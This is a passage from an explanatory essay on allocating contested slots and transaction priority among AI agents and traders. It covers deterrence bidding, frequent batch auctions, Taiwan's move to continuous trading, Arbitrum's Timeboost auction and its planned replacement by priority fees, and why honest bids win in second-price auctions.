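The team must also show that the user will choose to deter attackers, because the user might do better with a lower bid that leaves the attacker some profit. For *γ* = 0.5, their general proof covers only *k* of about 14.8 and above, where the user would keep $1.82. Their numerical simulations suggest that the condition against extra copies is enough for the user to choose deterrence. For arbitrage on two versions of the Ethereum exchange Uniswap, they estimate *γ* at 0.26 and 0.87. With *k* set to 3.01 to cover both, the user would keep 17 percent of the prize on one and 44.5 percent on the other.

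### Where the deterrence fails

PRECEDE does not suit a service that charges nothing for failed requests. As *γ* approaches zero, the minimum *k* and the bid needed to deter an attacker at any given *k* both grow without limit. An ordinary booking website would first have to start charging for failed requests, and customers might object to paying $3 when they didn't get the appointment.

The user also needs to know what the prize is worth to possible attackers. In the model, it is worth the same to everyone. A bid of $6.67 would not deter a rival who valued the repair slot at $15, and a rival might have good reason to value it more than the user does. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also assume that participants care only about their average profit, that no operator can leave out a request, and that nobody can predict the random draw. They have not tested the rule on language-model agents, which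 might misjudge the odds and enter anyway.

Most importantly for the repair slot, the attacker learns of the opportunity only by seeing the user's bid. If all ten agents receive the same cancellation notice, nobody has a head start. An agent that follows the paper's strategy bids $6.67 unless it has already seen another bid. If all ten agents bid $6.67 before seeing each other's bids, the winner would pay $6.67 and the nine losers $3.33 each, a total of $36.67 for a slot worth $10.

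Sensible agents would notice this danger and bid less or stay out. But an agent whose bid became visible first could deter the other nine and keep $3.33, which would give all ten a reason to race again. The shop could prevent this race by hiding the bids until the draw, but then no bid could deter anyone.

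## Does collecting requests into batches stop the race?

Hidden bids can settle a contest if the best bid wins outright instead of only improving the bidder's odds. A frequent batch auction does this by collecting requests over a short interval, treating them as simultaneous and choosing among them by price. Budish and colleagues proposed it for stock exchanges, with an auction as often as every tenth of a second, to end the race to reach stale offers.

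### One auction, step by step

During the interval, traders send orders to buy or sell shares, each with a limit price, and can change or withdraw them until it ends. Nobody else can see these orders. If they were visible, a fast trader could post a large false order to mislead the others and withdraw it at the last moment.

At the close, the exchange finds the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose six orders have arrived:

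| Trader | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | Buy 100 shares at up to $10.04 | Buys 100 |
| Buyer 2 | Buy 100 shares at up to $10.02 | Buys 100 |
| Buyer 3 | Buy 100 shares at up to $10.00 | Buys none |
| Seller 1 | Sell 100 shares at $9.99 or more | Sells 100 |
| Seller 2 | Sell 100 shares at $10.01 or more | Sells 25 |
| Seller 3 | Sell 300 shares at $10.01 or more | Sells 75 |

Every trade takes place at $10.01. At any lower price, only Seller 1 would sell. At $10.01, buyers want 200 shares and sellers offer 500, so the exchange has to ration the sellers. Seller 1, who would have accepted less, sells its whole order. Sellers 2 and 3 asked for exactly the clearing price and share the other 100 shares in proportion to the size of their orders. If either order had been waiting since an earlier batch, it would have been filled first, but arrival time within a batch makes no difference.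 Buyer 3's order carries over to the next auction.

A batch auction can protect a market maker from snipers after public news. In the earlier example, a market maker was offering a share at $100.01 when news raised its value to $100.11, and nine snipers raced to buy it. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the batch closes to cancel. If it doesn't, a sniper that bids $100.05 will lose to one that bids $100.06, and this competition raises the price to $100.11. The market maker then sells at the new value and loses nothing. At least two snipers must know the news for this to work, because a single one could still buy at the old price.

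### What a small speed advantage is worth

Suppose an auction is held every second, and a fast trader takes 2 milliseconds to respond to news while a slow one takes 5. If the news arrives in the first 995 milliseconds of the interval, both respond in time. If it arrives in the last 2, neither does, and both can respond in the next auction. The fast trader has an advantage only if the news arrives in the 3 milliseconds between.

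If news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, an advantage of *d* in an interval of length *T* matters for a share of the news equal to

*d*/*T*.

In the earlier example, 100 pieces of news a day each created a ten-cent prize. A trader who was 3 milliseconds faster than everybody else would collect $10 a day on a continuous exchange. With one-second batches, that advantage would matter for only 0.3 percent of the news, so the trader would collect 3 cents a day, far less than the $1 that speed costs.

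The interval also has to be longer when more shares are on offer. If market makers felt safe enough to offer 100 shares instead of one, the fast trader could expect $3 a day and would buy speed again. In the model by Budish and colleagues, nobody buys speed if *d*/*T* times the total prize is less than the cost of speed. With 100 shares on offer, the interval would have to be longer than three seconds. Budish and colleagues leave the best length to later research.

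### What happened when Taiwan stopped batching

The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran auctions throughout the trading day until 2020. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that overall market quality improved and suggested that a further cut to about 2 seconds would have helped.

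Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It expected more efficient trading and wanted participants to see information about orders before they traded, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere at the time, so researchers have had to compare Taiwan with other markets to separate the two effects. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko's *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2021) and Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) both did this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

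| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese stocks | The 100 largest | All listed stocks |
| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
| Periods compared | November 2019 to January 2020, and May to July 2020 | The years before and after the switch |
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1% | Down, saving investors NT$550 million to NT$1.36 billion a year |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled over five price levels |
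| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

Indriawan and colleagues also measured how far prices moved against market makers in the 15 seconds after a trade, which should capture losses to sniping. These losses rose by 36.4 percent relative to the Korean stocks, as the theory predicts. But before the switch, they accounted for only 4.7 of the roughly 22.4 basis points investors paid to trade. The other 17.7 covered market makers' remaining costs and profits. This part fell by 10.9 percent, perhaps because market makers could adjust their holdings at any time instead of once every five seconds. The total cost therefore rose only slightly. In the least-traded third of the stocks, the two effects cancelled out.

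Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an interest in continuous trading, and some of its figures are weaker than they look. Volume rose by 95 percent in Taiwan and 80 percent in Hong Kong, and the firm subtracts one from the other to get 15. But if Taiwan's volume had grown at Hong Kong's rate, it would have been only about 8 percent lower, which is much closer to the Korean comparison. Taiwan's own volatility fell by about 5.5 percent, so most of the 18 percent fall the firm gives comes from a rise in Hong Kong's volatility.

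The claimed saving is the least convincing figure. Citadel Securities had no spread to measure before the switch, because a batch auction has none, so it used price swings over two minutes as a substitute. By that measure, anything that calmed prices would count as cheaper trading. Indriawan and colleagues instead used the gap between the best buy and sell orders left unfilled after each auction, which is closer to a real spread.

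The disagreement about shares on offer is harder to resolve. One count covers only the best prices and the other covers five price levels, so both could be right. The exchange also introduced new order types on the same day, which may have changed how traders used the market.

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reports a third result, from Lee and colleagues. They found that the switch clearly made small and medium-sized companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but made large companies' prices only marginally more accurate. Fast traders took a larger share of the benefit, and individual investors lost more on smaller companies' shares. Citadel Securities, by contrast, found the largest increase in shares on offer among the 30 most-traded stocks.

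Sniping losses rose when batching ended, which supports the theory's central claim but doesn't establish that investors as a whole were better off with batches. Taiwan's interval was also five seconds, so many of the costs of waiting may not apply to the tenth-of-a-second auctions that Budish and colleagues have in mind.

### Batches in Europe and on blockchains

Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after EU rules limited trading in dark pools, venues that hide orders until they trade. According to a 2019 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority that Aldridge cites, 99.9 percent of the orders in these auctions took their price from another market. About 80 percent of trades happened at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on continuous exchanges. The auctions therefore provide little evidence of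 how batching would work if it had to set prices by itself.

Blockchains already batch transactions into blocks, but front-running still happens because whoever assembles a block chooses the order of its transactions, and each trade can have a different price. If the exchange had given every trade in the block the same price, the sandwich attacker in the earlier example would have gained nothing.

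Long intervals are a particular problem for exchanges that set prices by formula. A market maker can cancel a stale offer before the batch closes, but a pool of tokens keeps offering the old price until somebody trades with it. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) models one-second batches within Ethereum's twelve-second slots. It cites research in which faster blocks reduced losses for people who had put money into such pools. Shorter intervals could also attract more arbitrage traders, but the paper's model does not measure this effect.

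### Waiting, thin batches and the rush at the close

A trader who arrives at a random moment waits half an interval on average. That is 50 milliseconds when auctions run every tenth of a second, and 2.5 seconds with Taiwan's five-second interval. Aldridge argues that this delay matters because no new price can form between auctions. In a simulation of traders with different waiting costs, Aldridge found that a continuous exchange produced 52 percent more total benefit than a batch auction. Budish and colleagues accept that waiting has a cost but think it is small at these speeds. Both positions imply that an interval can be too long, which delays trades, or too short, which brings back part of the race.

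Traders also have a reason to wait until just before the close, when they have the latest news. This can cause a rush even though orders are sealed and waiting doesn't let traders see and beat a rival's bid. A server that easily handles ten requests over an hour might fail if all ten arrive in the last few milliseconds. An operator should therefore accept requests early and let agents revise them.

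Many batches will contain no trade. Budish (2016), in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, expects this for most securities in most tenth-of-a-second intervals, and doesn't consider it a problem because unfilled orders carry over. But thin batches weaken the protection against sniping, because if only one fast trader learns the news before the batch closes, nobody else bids the price up.

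The rule for ties can also distort orders. Citadel Securities points out that dividing shares in proportion to order size encourages traders to send larger orders. In the example above, Seller 2 would have sold 75 shares instead of 25 by offering 900 instead of 100. On an exchange, the risk of having to trade the full amount limits the temptation to exaggerate.

### Why exchanges have kept continuous trading

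Exchanges sell traders the speed they need to race. For example, traders who want to be fast on Nasdaq can rent space beside its computers only from Nasdaq. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) estimate that the three main US exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from selling speed in 2015 and $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022. Meanwhile, competition has reduced the average trading fee to about a hundredth of a cent per share.

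Budish, Lee and Shim argue that the first US stock exchange to adopt batching would win business and could charge a higher fee, even though traders might be expected to stay where everybody else trades. Any exchange can trade any US share, and the rules require exchanges to respect better prices elsewhere, so investors can easily find the best offer. Market makers on a batch exchange could offer better prices because they would lose less to snipers.

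An exchange that switched to batches could charge a higher fee, but its rivals could then copy it. Competition would drive the fee back down, and none of the exchanges could still sell speed. Each exchange would gain by being the only one to switch, but all would be worse off if they all did, so they may prefer to keep the current system. The model suggests that regulators could encourage a switch without requiring one, for instance by giving the first adopter a period without imitators.

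No large US exchange has tested this prediction by replacing continuous trading. Cboe got permission in 2021 to run periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading alongside them. Indriawan and colleagues add that exchanges earn more when volume rises, as it did in Taiwan after the switch, even if the extra trades come from snipers.

An online service that sells AI agents faster access would face the same conflict of interest. It might also lack the conditions that would help a batch exchange attract customers. For example, a driver whose agent wants a particular shop's last appointment can't get that appointment from a competitor.

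### How long should agents have?

Trading firms differ in speed by thousandths of a second or less, but language models can differ by much more. Suppose one agent needs 2 seconds to decide whether it wants the repair slot and another needs 32. Then *d* is 30 seconds, and a tenth-of-a-second batch would not help the slower agent, because the faster one would always get into an earlier batch.

*Libra* (2019), a paper on fair ordering for exchanges, gives a formula for two competitors when the system chooses at random between requests in the same batch. The slower one wins with probability

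½ × (*T* − *d*)/*T*.

For the two agents, this gives:

| Interval | Share of openings that only the faster agent can catch | Slower agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 100% | 0% |
| 1 minute | 50% | 25% |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 45% |
| 10 minutes | 5% | 47.5% |
| 50 minutes | 1% | 49.5% |

The first few minutes make most of the difference. A 50-minute interval would be acceptable for a repair next week but useless for computing time that an agent needs now. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) similarly criticizes fixed batches as potentially inefficient when participants' delays differ widely.

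The repair shop could start the interval when it announces a free appointment and close it a minute later. Both agents would then always respond in time, so the slower one would need only 32 seconds, not most of an hour. A stock exchange can't do this because news about shares comes from outside and can arrive just before an auction closes. The calculation with *d*/*T* applies when the timing of the interval is independent of the event.

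The announcement has to reach all the agents at about the same time, and the interval has to allow for slow responses. Response times can rise sharply when many agents use the same model, as the experiment with a busy graphics processor showed. But if the shop set its deadline to suit the slowest possible agent, every customer would have to wait that long. A faster model would also keep one advantage, because it could check more alternatives before the deadline. This seems less wasteful than a race, since the extra speed would at least help the agent make a better decision.

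### A batch without prices still needs a tie-break

If the shop doesn't accept bids, batching alone doesn't determine who gets the appointment. When the batch closes, the shop has ten valid requests and one slot. If it chooses the earliest request in the batch, agents will race to submit first, just as they did without batching. A fixed order or a lottery avoids that race but brings back the contests over identifiers, hashes and extra entries.

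Sharing in proportion to demand works only for things the operator can divide, and it encourages agents to exaggerate their needs. Suppose ten agents each need 10 hours of computing time and only 50 hours are available. If they all ask honestly, each gets 5. If one asks for 22.5 hours while the others still ask for 10, it gets the full 10 hours it needs and the others get about 4.4 each. If unused hours are free, the agent risks nothing by exaggerating, unlike a trader on an exchange.

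Even an auction can end in a tie. All ten agents value the repair slot at $10, so they could all bid $10, and the shop would have to draw lots. But the winner would pay $10 for something worth $10, so no agent would have a reason to spend money on winning the draw. If the shop gave the slot away, winning the draw would be worth the full $10.

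## What happened when Arbitrum sold priority instead of giving it to the fastest?

An operator can sell places in the queue without changing the rest of its system. Arbitrum did this after years of ordering transactions only by arrival time, which led traders to flood the network with duplicates. In April 2025 it began auctioning a 200-millisecond head start through a system called Timeboost. In September 2026 it decided to drop the auction and order transactions by priority fee, as Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, had recommended in *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026). The Arbitrum DAO, in which holders of the network's token vote on its rules and spending, made both decisions and receives most of the money.

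### A head start for one minute

To sell the head start for the minute from 12:01 to 12:02, Timeboost goes through four steps:

1. From 12:00:00 to 12:00:45, traders send sealed bids. For most of Timeboost's first year, the lowest permitted bid, or reserve price, was 0.001 ether, worth a few dollars.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A trader who bids alone pays the reserve price.
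3. Arbitrum uses the last 15 seconds before 12:01 to record the winner on the blockchain.
4. From 12:01 to 12:02, the sequencer handles the winner's transactions as soon as they arrive, through a channel called the express lane. It holds back everybody else's for 200 milliseconds.

Each of the two queues is still first-come, first-served. Suppose a price changes and an ordinary trader's transaction reaches the sequencer 10 milliseconds later. The sequencer adds a 200-millisecond delay, so the express-lane holder goes first if its transaction arrives less than 210 milliseconds after the price change. A rival whose connection is 5 milliseconds faster than the holder's no longer wins. The holder can't read other traders' pending transactions, because Arbitrum's mempool is private.

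Charging the second-highest bid makes bidding simpler for a trader who knows what the minute is worth. A trader who expects to earn $20 can bid $20 and will pay only $12 if that is the next-highest bid. Bidding less would not lower the price, but the trader could lose the auction.

Mamageishvili, Kelkar and colleagues had proposed a different way to sell priority in *Buying Time* (2023). Their design scored each transaction on both its arrival time and its bid, so a trader who arrived slightly late could still go first by paying more. Traders would have bid on each opportunity after seeing it, whereas the version Arbitrum launched requires them to bid for a whole minute of priority before that minute begins.

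### How a head start reduces duplicates

*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) adds an auctioned head start to the contest over duplicate requests. In the earlier example, ten agents compete for a $10 repair slot, and each sends 90 copies of its request at a cost of one cent per copy. Suppose a copy takes 100 milliseconds to arrive on average, and the shop auctions a head start of 2 milliseconds.

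One of the nine agents that lost the auction can still get the slot, but only if none of the winner's copies arrives during the head start and one of its own copies then comes first. Let the winner send *w* copies and each of the others *m*. With a head start of *T* and an average delay of *D*, each of the others gets the slot with probability

*m*/(*w* + 9*m*) × e^(−*w* × *T*/*D*).

The last term is the chance that the winner's copies all miss the head start. It shrinks quickly as the winner sends more copies, so the other agents have little reason to send many. In equilibrium, the winner sends about 99 copies and the others about four each. The shop receives 135 requests instead of 900.

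The auction leaves the agents worse off. Before it, they spent $9 on copies and kept $1 between them. Now they spend only $1.35 on copies, but the head start is worth about $8.65 to whoever wins it, and competition pushes its price up to that amount, so together they keep about one cent. If the shop collects the fee for each copy, its income rises from $9 to almost $10, and it has far fewer requests to handle.

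Capponi and Zhu prove that selling a head start of any size likewise reduces the total number of copies and earns the operator more money. They also find that when there are many traders, selling the head start to several of them can reduce the number of copies further. The model assumes that everyone knows what the prize is worth before bidding, which turned out to describe Arbitrum poorly.

### Did duplicates fall?

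Capponi and Zhu tested the prediction with data from 17 February to 17 June 2025, two months on either side of the launch. As in Zhu's other paper, they counted identical transactions from one sender within two seconds as duplicates. They did not try to pick out arbitrage trades, because traders often use private programs whose purpose is hard to identify, so their count includes some harmless repeats, such as a wallet's automatic retries.

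To separate the auction's effect from changes in the market, Capponi and Zhu compared the change on Arbitrum after April 2025 with the change over the same days on Base, Optimism, Polygon and Avalanche, which kept their ordering rules. These four networks put transactions with higher fees first but break ties by arrival time, so traders on them send duplicates too. Capponi and Zhu also adjusted for fees and trading volume.

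Duplicates on Arbitrum fell by 0.70 standard deviations relative to the other networks. This unit allows comparison between networks of very different sizes, but gives little idea of how many transactions disappeared. Estimates from a second analysis, of Arbitrum alone, imply that duplicates were 36 to 44 percent lower after the launch than expected from market conditions alone.

The evidence that duplicates fell is fairly good, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Only one network introduced the auction, only four serve as comparisons, and the daily number of duplicates on Arbitrum varied enormously. The result held when Capponi and Zhu used a five-second window, changed the dates they compared, and calculated the uncertainty differently.

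Revenue rose by 0.71 standard deviations relative to the other networks. Capponi and Zhu define revenue as the fees from failed duplicates plus the price paid in the auction. This is the right quantity for testing their model, but it leaves out ordinary fees, so we can't tell from it whether Arbitrum's total income went up.

They also report that transactions without priority failed more often after the launch, as one would expect if the express-lane holder took more of the contested trades. Their main tables do not give the size of this increase.

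### What was left in the express lane

Messias and Ferreira Torres studied Timeboost's full first year, to 13 April 2026. Their data cover 494,608 auctions and 48.5 million express-lane transactions, of which 30.49 percent failed. They conclude that Timeboost moved spam from the ordinary queue to the express lane rather than effectively reducing it.

That result is compatible with the fall in duplicates. Capponi and Zhu estimate how much the auction changed the number of duplicates, while Messias and Ferreira Torres describe the traffic that remained. If an auction cut duplicates from 100,000 a day to 60,000, the effect would be large, but researchers examining the network afterwards would still find 60,000 a day.

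The two papers also count different things. A trader can send a single transaction, without duplicates, that fails because the price moved while it was on its way. But the duplicates model does predict a high failure rate in the express lane. In the repair-slot example, the winner of the head start sends 99 copies, slightly more than it would have sent without the auction, and at least 98 of them fail. The total number of copies falls because the other nine agents almost stop sending them.

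The 30 percent also can't be compared with the failure rate before the launch, when there was no express lane. Most express-lane transactions are attempts at contested trades, while Arbitrum's total includes ordinary payments that rarely fail. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that the failure rate for all transactions fell from 13.83 percent before the launch to 12.61 percent after it. Express-lane failures made up only 1.38 percentage points of the later figure. Their own numbers therefore give little support to the idea that the spam simply moved, but without comparison networks, these numbers also can't show that Timeboost caused the decline.

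These figures also imply that about 11.8 percent of transactions outside the express lane failed after the launch, a lower rate than before. Capponi and Zhu report an increase for the same group, but they studied a much shorter period and adjusted for market conditions.

The concentration of winners is harder to dispute, since three firms won 99.74 percent of the auctions. Two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, won 45.7 percent and about 32 percent respectively. Almost all the rest went to Kairos, a service that resells access to the express lane. A typical auction received two bids.

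Selini and Wintermute mainly used the lane to trade on price differences between Arbitrum and conventional crypto exchanges such as Binance. The price changes first on Binance, so a trader who reacts 200 milliseconds ahead of everyone else can buy at the old price on Arbitrum. The race between Chicago and New York works the same way. Traders used the lane much less for arbitrage entirely within Arbitrum, and 89 percent of those trades went through the ordinary queue. Selini earned about 116 ether from on-chain arbitrage in the express lane, far less than the 1,009 ether it paid for access.

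### Bidding before the opportunity appears

A trader who bids for the next minute has to guess how prices will move during it. In *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026) measured how well traders guessed. They estimated the profit on each trade that Wintermute or Selini made through the express lane by valuing the purchase at Binance's price five seconds later. They then compared each minute's profit, counting only profitable trades, with the bids for that minute.

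When Wintermute won, the correlation between its bid and its profit was 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For Selini it was 0.12. Differences in bids accounted for about a tenth of the minute-to-minute variation in Wintermute's profits and about a hundredth of the variation in Selini's.

Bids tracked profit much better over longer periods. When Öz and colleagues ranked whole hours by average bid and by profit, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.80. The firms could evidently tell a busy hour from a quiet one, but not which minutes within it would be valuable.

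This uncertainty favours large firms, which can accept losses in some minutes because they expect to recover them in others. It also exposes bidders to the winner's curse. If several traders estimate the value of the same minute, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated it most, so a careful trader bids less than its own estimate. A small trader who needs priority for one transaction must still buy the full minute. Messias and Ferreira Torres report that express-lane holders used the lane in only about 11 percent of the blocks in their minutes.

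One trader, commenting on the proposal to replace Timeboost, said competing with Wintermute was impossible. Wintermute had enough capital to make a huge number of trades in a minute, so a minute of priority was worth more to it than to traders with less money. Entropy, a firm that advises on Arbitrum's governance, reported in the same discussion that the auction captured only 1.74 percent of the revenue from on-chain arbitrage. On Base, priority fees captured 7.34 percent.

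### How resale weakened the auction

Kairos offered a way around the forecasting problem by buying a minute in the auction and selling express-lane access for individual transactions during that minute. About every 100 milliseconds, it collected its customers' transactions, ranked them mainly by how much they offered to pay, and sent them through the express lane. A customer could therefore bid after seeing an opportunity and pay only for the transactions that needed priority.

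Kairos attracted few customers at first. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that it paid 301 ether for express-lane access over the year and received 12 ether in payments visible on the blockchain. More than a fifth of those payments were for the smallest possible amount, a billionth of a billionth of an ether. Kairos then added a service, paid for privately, for traders who work between Arbitrum and conventional exchanges. On 12 February 2026, Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding competitively in the auction and began getting access through Kairos.

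An auction with two main bidders loses most of its competition if both go through the same reseller. Suppose Wintermute expects to earn $20 from having priority for the next minute and Selini expects $18. If they bid against each other, Wintermute wins and pays $18. If both buy from Kairos and stay out of the auction, Kairos may win priority for the reserve price of $3, leaving the three firms $15 more to divide.

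Öz and colleagues tracked what happened:

| Period in 2026 | Reserve price, ether | Rounds won by Kairos | Typical price paid, as a share of the highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 | 1.4% | 62.7% |
| 12–18 February | 0.001 | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 | 23.7% of the few rounds with a bid | Too few bids to compare |
| 25 February–12 March | 0.001 | 78.4% | 14.8% |

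Arbitrum responded to the first low prices by raising the reserve price more than sevenfold. Over the next week, only 194 of roughly 10,000 rounds received a bid, so Arbitrum restored the old reserve price. All three firms then bid in 85 percent of rounds, but competition was limited because Wintermute and Selini mostly bid close to the reserve. Kairos bid much more and usually won, but the other two firms' low bids kept the price it paid low.

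An unidentified bidder briefly disrupted this arrangement. Kairos had been bidding exactly 0.004 ether in most rounds. On 17 February, the new bidder began bidding 0.00397 ether. Because the winner pays the second-highest bid, this made Kairos pay almost its full bid. The new bidder won only 13 rounds but set the price in 1,238. Anyone who always bids the same amount in a second-price auction risks this if rivals can see past bids.

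Kairos could also have helped the market by reselling priority to whichever trader could make best use of it at each moment. In that case, more traders should have used the lane and their total profit should have risen. Öz and colleagues found that the same two firms still dominated and that their estimated trading profits stayed about the same, while the auction's revenue fell. They conclude that weaker competition is the best explanation, but they do not claim that the firms had an agreement. Because the firms paid Kairos privately, outsiders can't tell who kept the savings.

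The race also reappeared inside the resale service. According to Messias and Ferreira Torres, 40.8 percent of the transactions that Kairos sent through the express lane failed, a higher share than for either trading firm. In one block, the first two of Kairos's six transactions succeeded and the last four failed. When the researchers replayed each one separately from the start of the block, all six succeeded. Kairos had apparently checked each transaction by itself and missed that the earlier ones would make the later ones fail. The four that failed paid Kairos nothing, so its customers could try for the same trade without paying Kairos when they lost.

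Arbitrum's income fell. Timeboost had earned $2 million in its first three months, according to The Block's *Arbitrum transaction ordering system Timeboost generates $2 million in fees*. After the change in February 2026, the average price of a minute fell from between $10 and $30 to $5.65, and Entropy put the revenue at about $2 million a year. Offchain Labs' *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026) describes how, on 27 April, Arbitrum began recalculating the reserve price every minute from observed market behaviour. This can limit the loss when bidders stop competing, but the seller must estimate the value of the next minute, which the trading firms could not do well.

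### Ordering by priority fee

Arbitrum's replacement rule lets traders bid on each transaction when they send it. Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* gives two reasons for the change. Few traders want to build special software and forecast a whole minute of profits. Some newer exchanges need to update their prices on the blockchain many times a minute, which is difficult if another firm holds the only express lane.

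The new rule divides time into rounds of 125 milliseconds, two for each of Arbitrum's 250-millisecond blocks. Transactions that arrive during one round wait until the next one begins. The sequencer then sorts the waiting transactions by priority fee, highest first, and breaks ties by order of arrival. It adds them to the block until the block is full or the round ends.

A transaction with a low fee might wait indefinitely while others keep paying more, so the sequencer moves waiting transactions up the ranking after each round. The size of this boost is

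*p*/(2 × *K*),

where *p* is the priority of the last transaction that got in and *K* is the number of rounds per block. With two rounds per block, the boost is a quarter of *p*. Suppose a user offers no priority fee and the last transaction to get in always has a priority of 4. The user's transaction ranks as if it had offered 1 after the first round, 2 after the second, 3 after the third and 4 after the fourth. It then ties with the last successful transaction and goes ahead because it arrived earlier. The user waits about half a second and still pays no priority fee.

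Traders will pay what they bid instead of the second-highest bid, so they have to guess the lowest bid that will win. They can't watch rivals' bids and raise their own, as bots did in Ethereum's bidding wars, because Arbitrum's mempool remains private. One participant in the discussion of the proposal worried that ordering by fee would allow sandwich attacks. Offchain Labs replied that the order becomes public only after the sequencer has fixed it, so outsiders can't get ahead of a transaction they have seen. Users still have to trust the sequencer's operator not to misuse what it can read.

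*Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) reports that the final vote passed on 23 September 2026. The vote authorised Offchain Labs to switch on the new rule once testing was complete. Anchuri and colleagues, who work at Offchain Labs, noted in early October that no network with this kind of ordering yet ran rounds shorter than 200 milliseconds. Arbitrum's documentation still described activation as a future step in late October, and the proposal's forum page had no notice of activation in late November. Arbitrum was therefore probably still using Timeboost at the start of December 2026, and there are no results from the new rule to report.

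### Where traders can still race

Ordering by fee within short rounds is a form of batching, so when rounds last *T*, a speed advantage of *d* again matters in a share *d*/*T* of cases. Anchuri and colleagues put the typical delay for arbitrage traders at 10 to 40 milliseconds, so a trader at the fast end is 30 milliseconds ahead of one at the slow end. With 125-millisecond rounds, the faster trader gets into an earlier round 24 percent of the time and wins regardless of what the slower one bids. The other 76 percent of the time, both are in the same round and the higher fee wins.

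For two years, Offchain Labs may set the number of rounds per block anywhere from one to ten without another vote. With one round, the faster trader's automatic wins would fall to 12 percent. With ten, each round would last 25 milliseconds, and a trader 30 milliseconds behind would always be in a later round. The proposal acknowledges that the rule turns into first-come ordering if the rounds become too short. One participant in the discussion wanted a public announcement before any change, since this setting determines how much speed is worth.

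Experience on Base suggests that speed decides only a small share of contests when rounds last 200 milliseconds. In July 2025, Base split its two-second auctions into ten shorter ones. Anchuri and colleagues found that, in 5.4 to 6.6 percent of contested opportunities over the following month, a trader who offered a higher fee lost to a rival who had got into the previous short auction with a lower one. The share was 1.9 to 2.7 percent when weighted by the fee the winner paid. Some of the higher-fee transactions may have failed for other reasons, so the true share is probably lower.

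These percentages are well below the 15 percent that the *d*/*T* formula gives for a 30-millisecond gap on Base. Perhaps most serious competitors there have similar delays. Traders who are too slow may also have stopped trying, and so would not appear among the failed attempts. Results on Arbitrum could differ because its rounds are shorter and many of its traders have very fast connections.

Shorter auctions also reduced what traders paid. Compared with similarly active accounts that did not compete for priority, arbitrage traders on Base cut their priority fees by 0.187 gwei per unit of gas, or 59 percent. The researchers chose these traders partly because they bid high, and high bidders tend to bid less later even if nothing changes. When they were chosen using only data from before the change, the fall was 0.120 gwei. Still, an operator that shortens its auctions to make a network more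 responsive should expect lower bids and more contests decided by speed.

Networks that order transactions by fee can still attract duplicates, because arrival time decides the order when fees are equal. Capponi and Zhu explain that on these networks, bots that want to trade just after somebody else usually offer no priority fee and send many transactions instead.

Blind probing may even become easier on Arbitrum, because bots will be able to offer a low fee to land behind other people's trades, as they do on Base. A bot could send one low-fee probe every round, or about 690,000 a day, without precise timing. Whether this is worthwhile will depend on the basic fee charged on every transaction.

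Traders may also be able to pay for earlier information. A second proposal in the September vote, *[Constitutional] AIP Fast Feed*, creates a paid data stream that shows the order of transactions sooner than the free one. Subscribers cannot change an order that the sequencer has already fixed, but if a large purchase has just moved the price on one exchange, they could learn of it early enough to bid in the next round, while others are still waiting for the news. Almost all the subscription money would go to the DAO, so it would earn more if traders placed a higher value on getting information first.

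## Should AI agents bid for shared compute, slots and tools?

An agent bidding for a repair appointment has an easier task than Arbitrum's traders, who had to bid for a minute of priority before they knew what it would be worth. The agent's principal can tell it how much the appointment is worth.

In the examples so far, the slot was worth $10 to everyone, so it made no difference who got it. Suppose instead that it is worth $10 to one principal, $9 to another, and so on down to $1 for the tenth. The winner of a lottery would value the slot at $5.50 on average, while an auction can give it to the principal who values it at $10.

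### Why honest bids win in a second-price auction

Each agent sends the shop one sealed bid before a deadline. The highest bidder gets the slot and pays the second-highest bid. If all ten agents bid what the slot is worth to their principals, the agent that bids $10 wins and pays $9, which leaves its principal $1 better off.

An agent whose principal values the slot at $7 might wonder whether to bid a little more or less than that. Its gain depends on the highest bid among its rivals:

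| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding $6 | Gain from bidding $7 | Gain from bidding $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $6.50 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $7.50 | $0 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| $9.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose a slot is worth $7 to an agent, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding $8 instead of $7 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $7 and $8, and then the agent pays more than the slot is worth. Bidding $6 changes it only when the best rival bid is between $6 and $7, and then the agent loses a slot it could have had for less than $7. Bidding $7 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do, so the agent doesn't have to predict their bids.

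If the winner paid its own bid, the $10 agent would want to bid just over $9, but it would have to guess that figure. If it guessed too low, the slot could go to an agent that values it less. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as traders, makes winners pay their own bids because under a second-price rule the best strategy would be simply to bid what the item is worth to the bidder.

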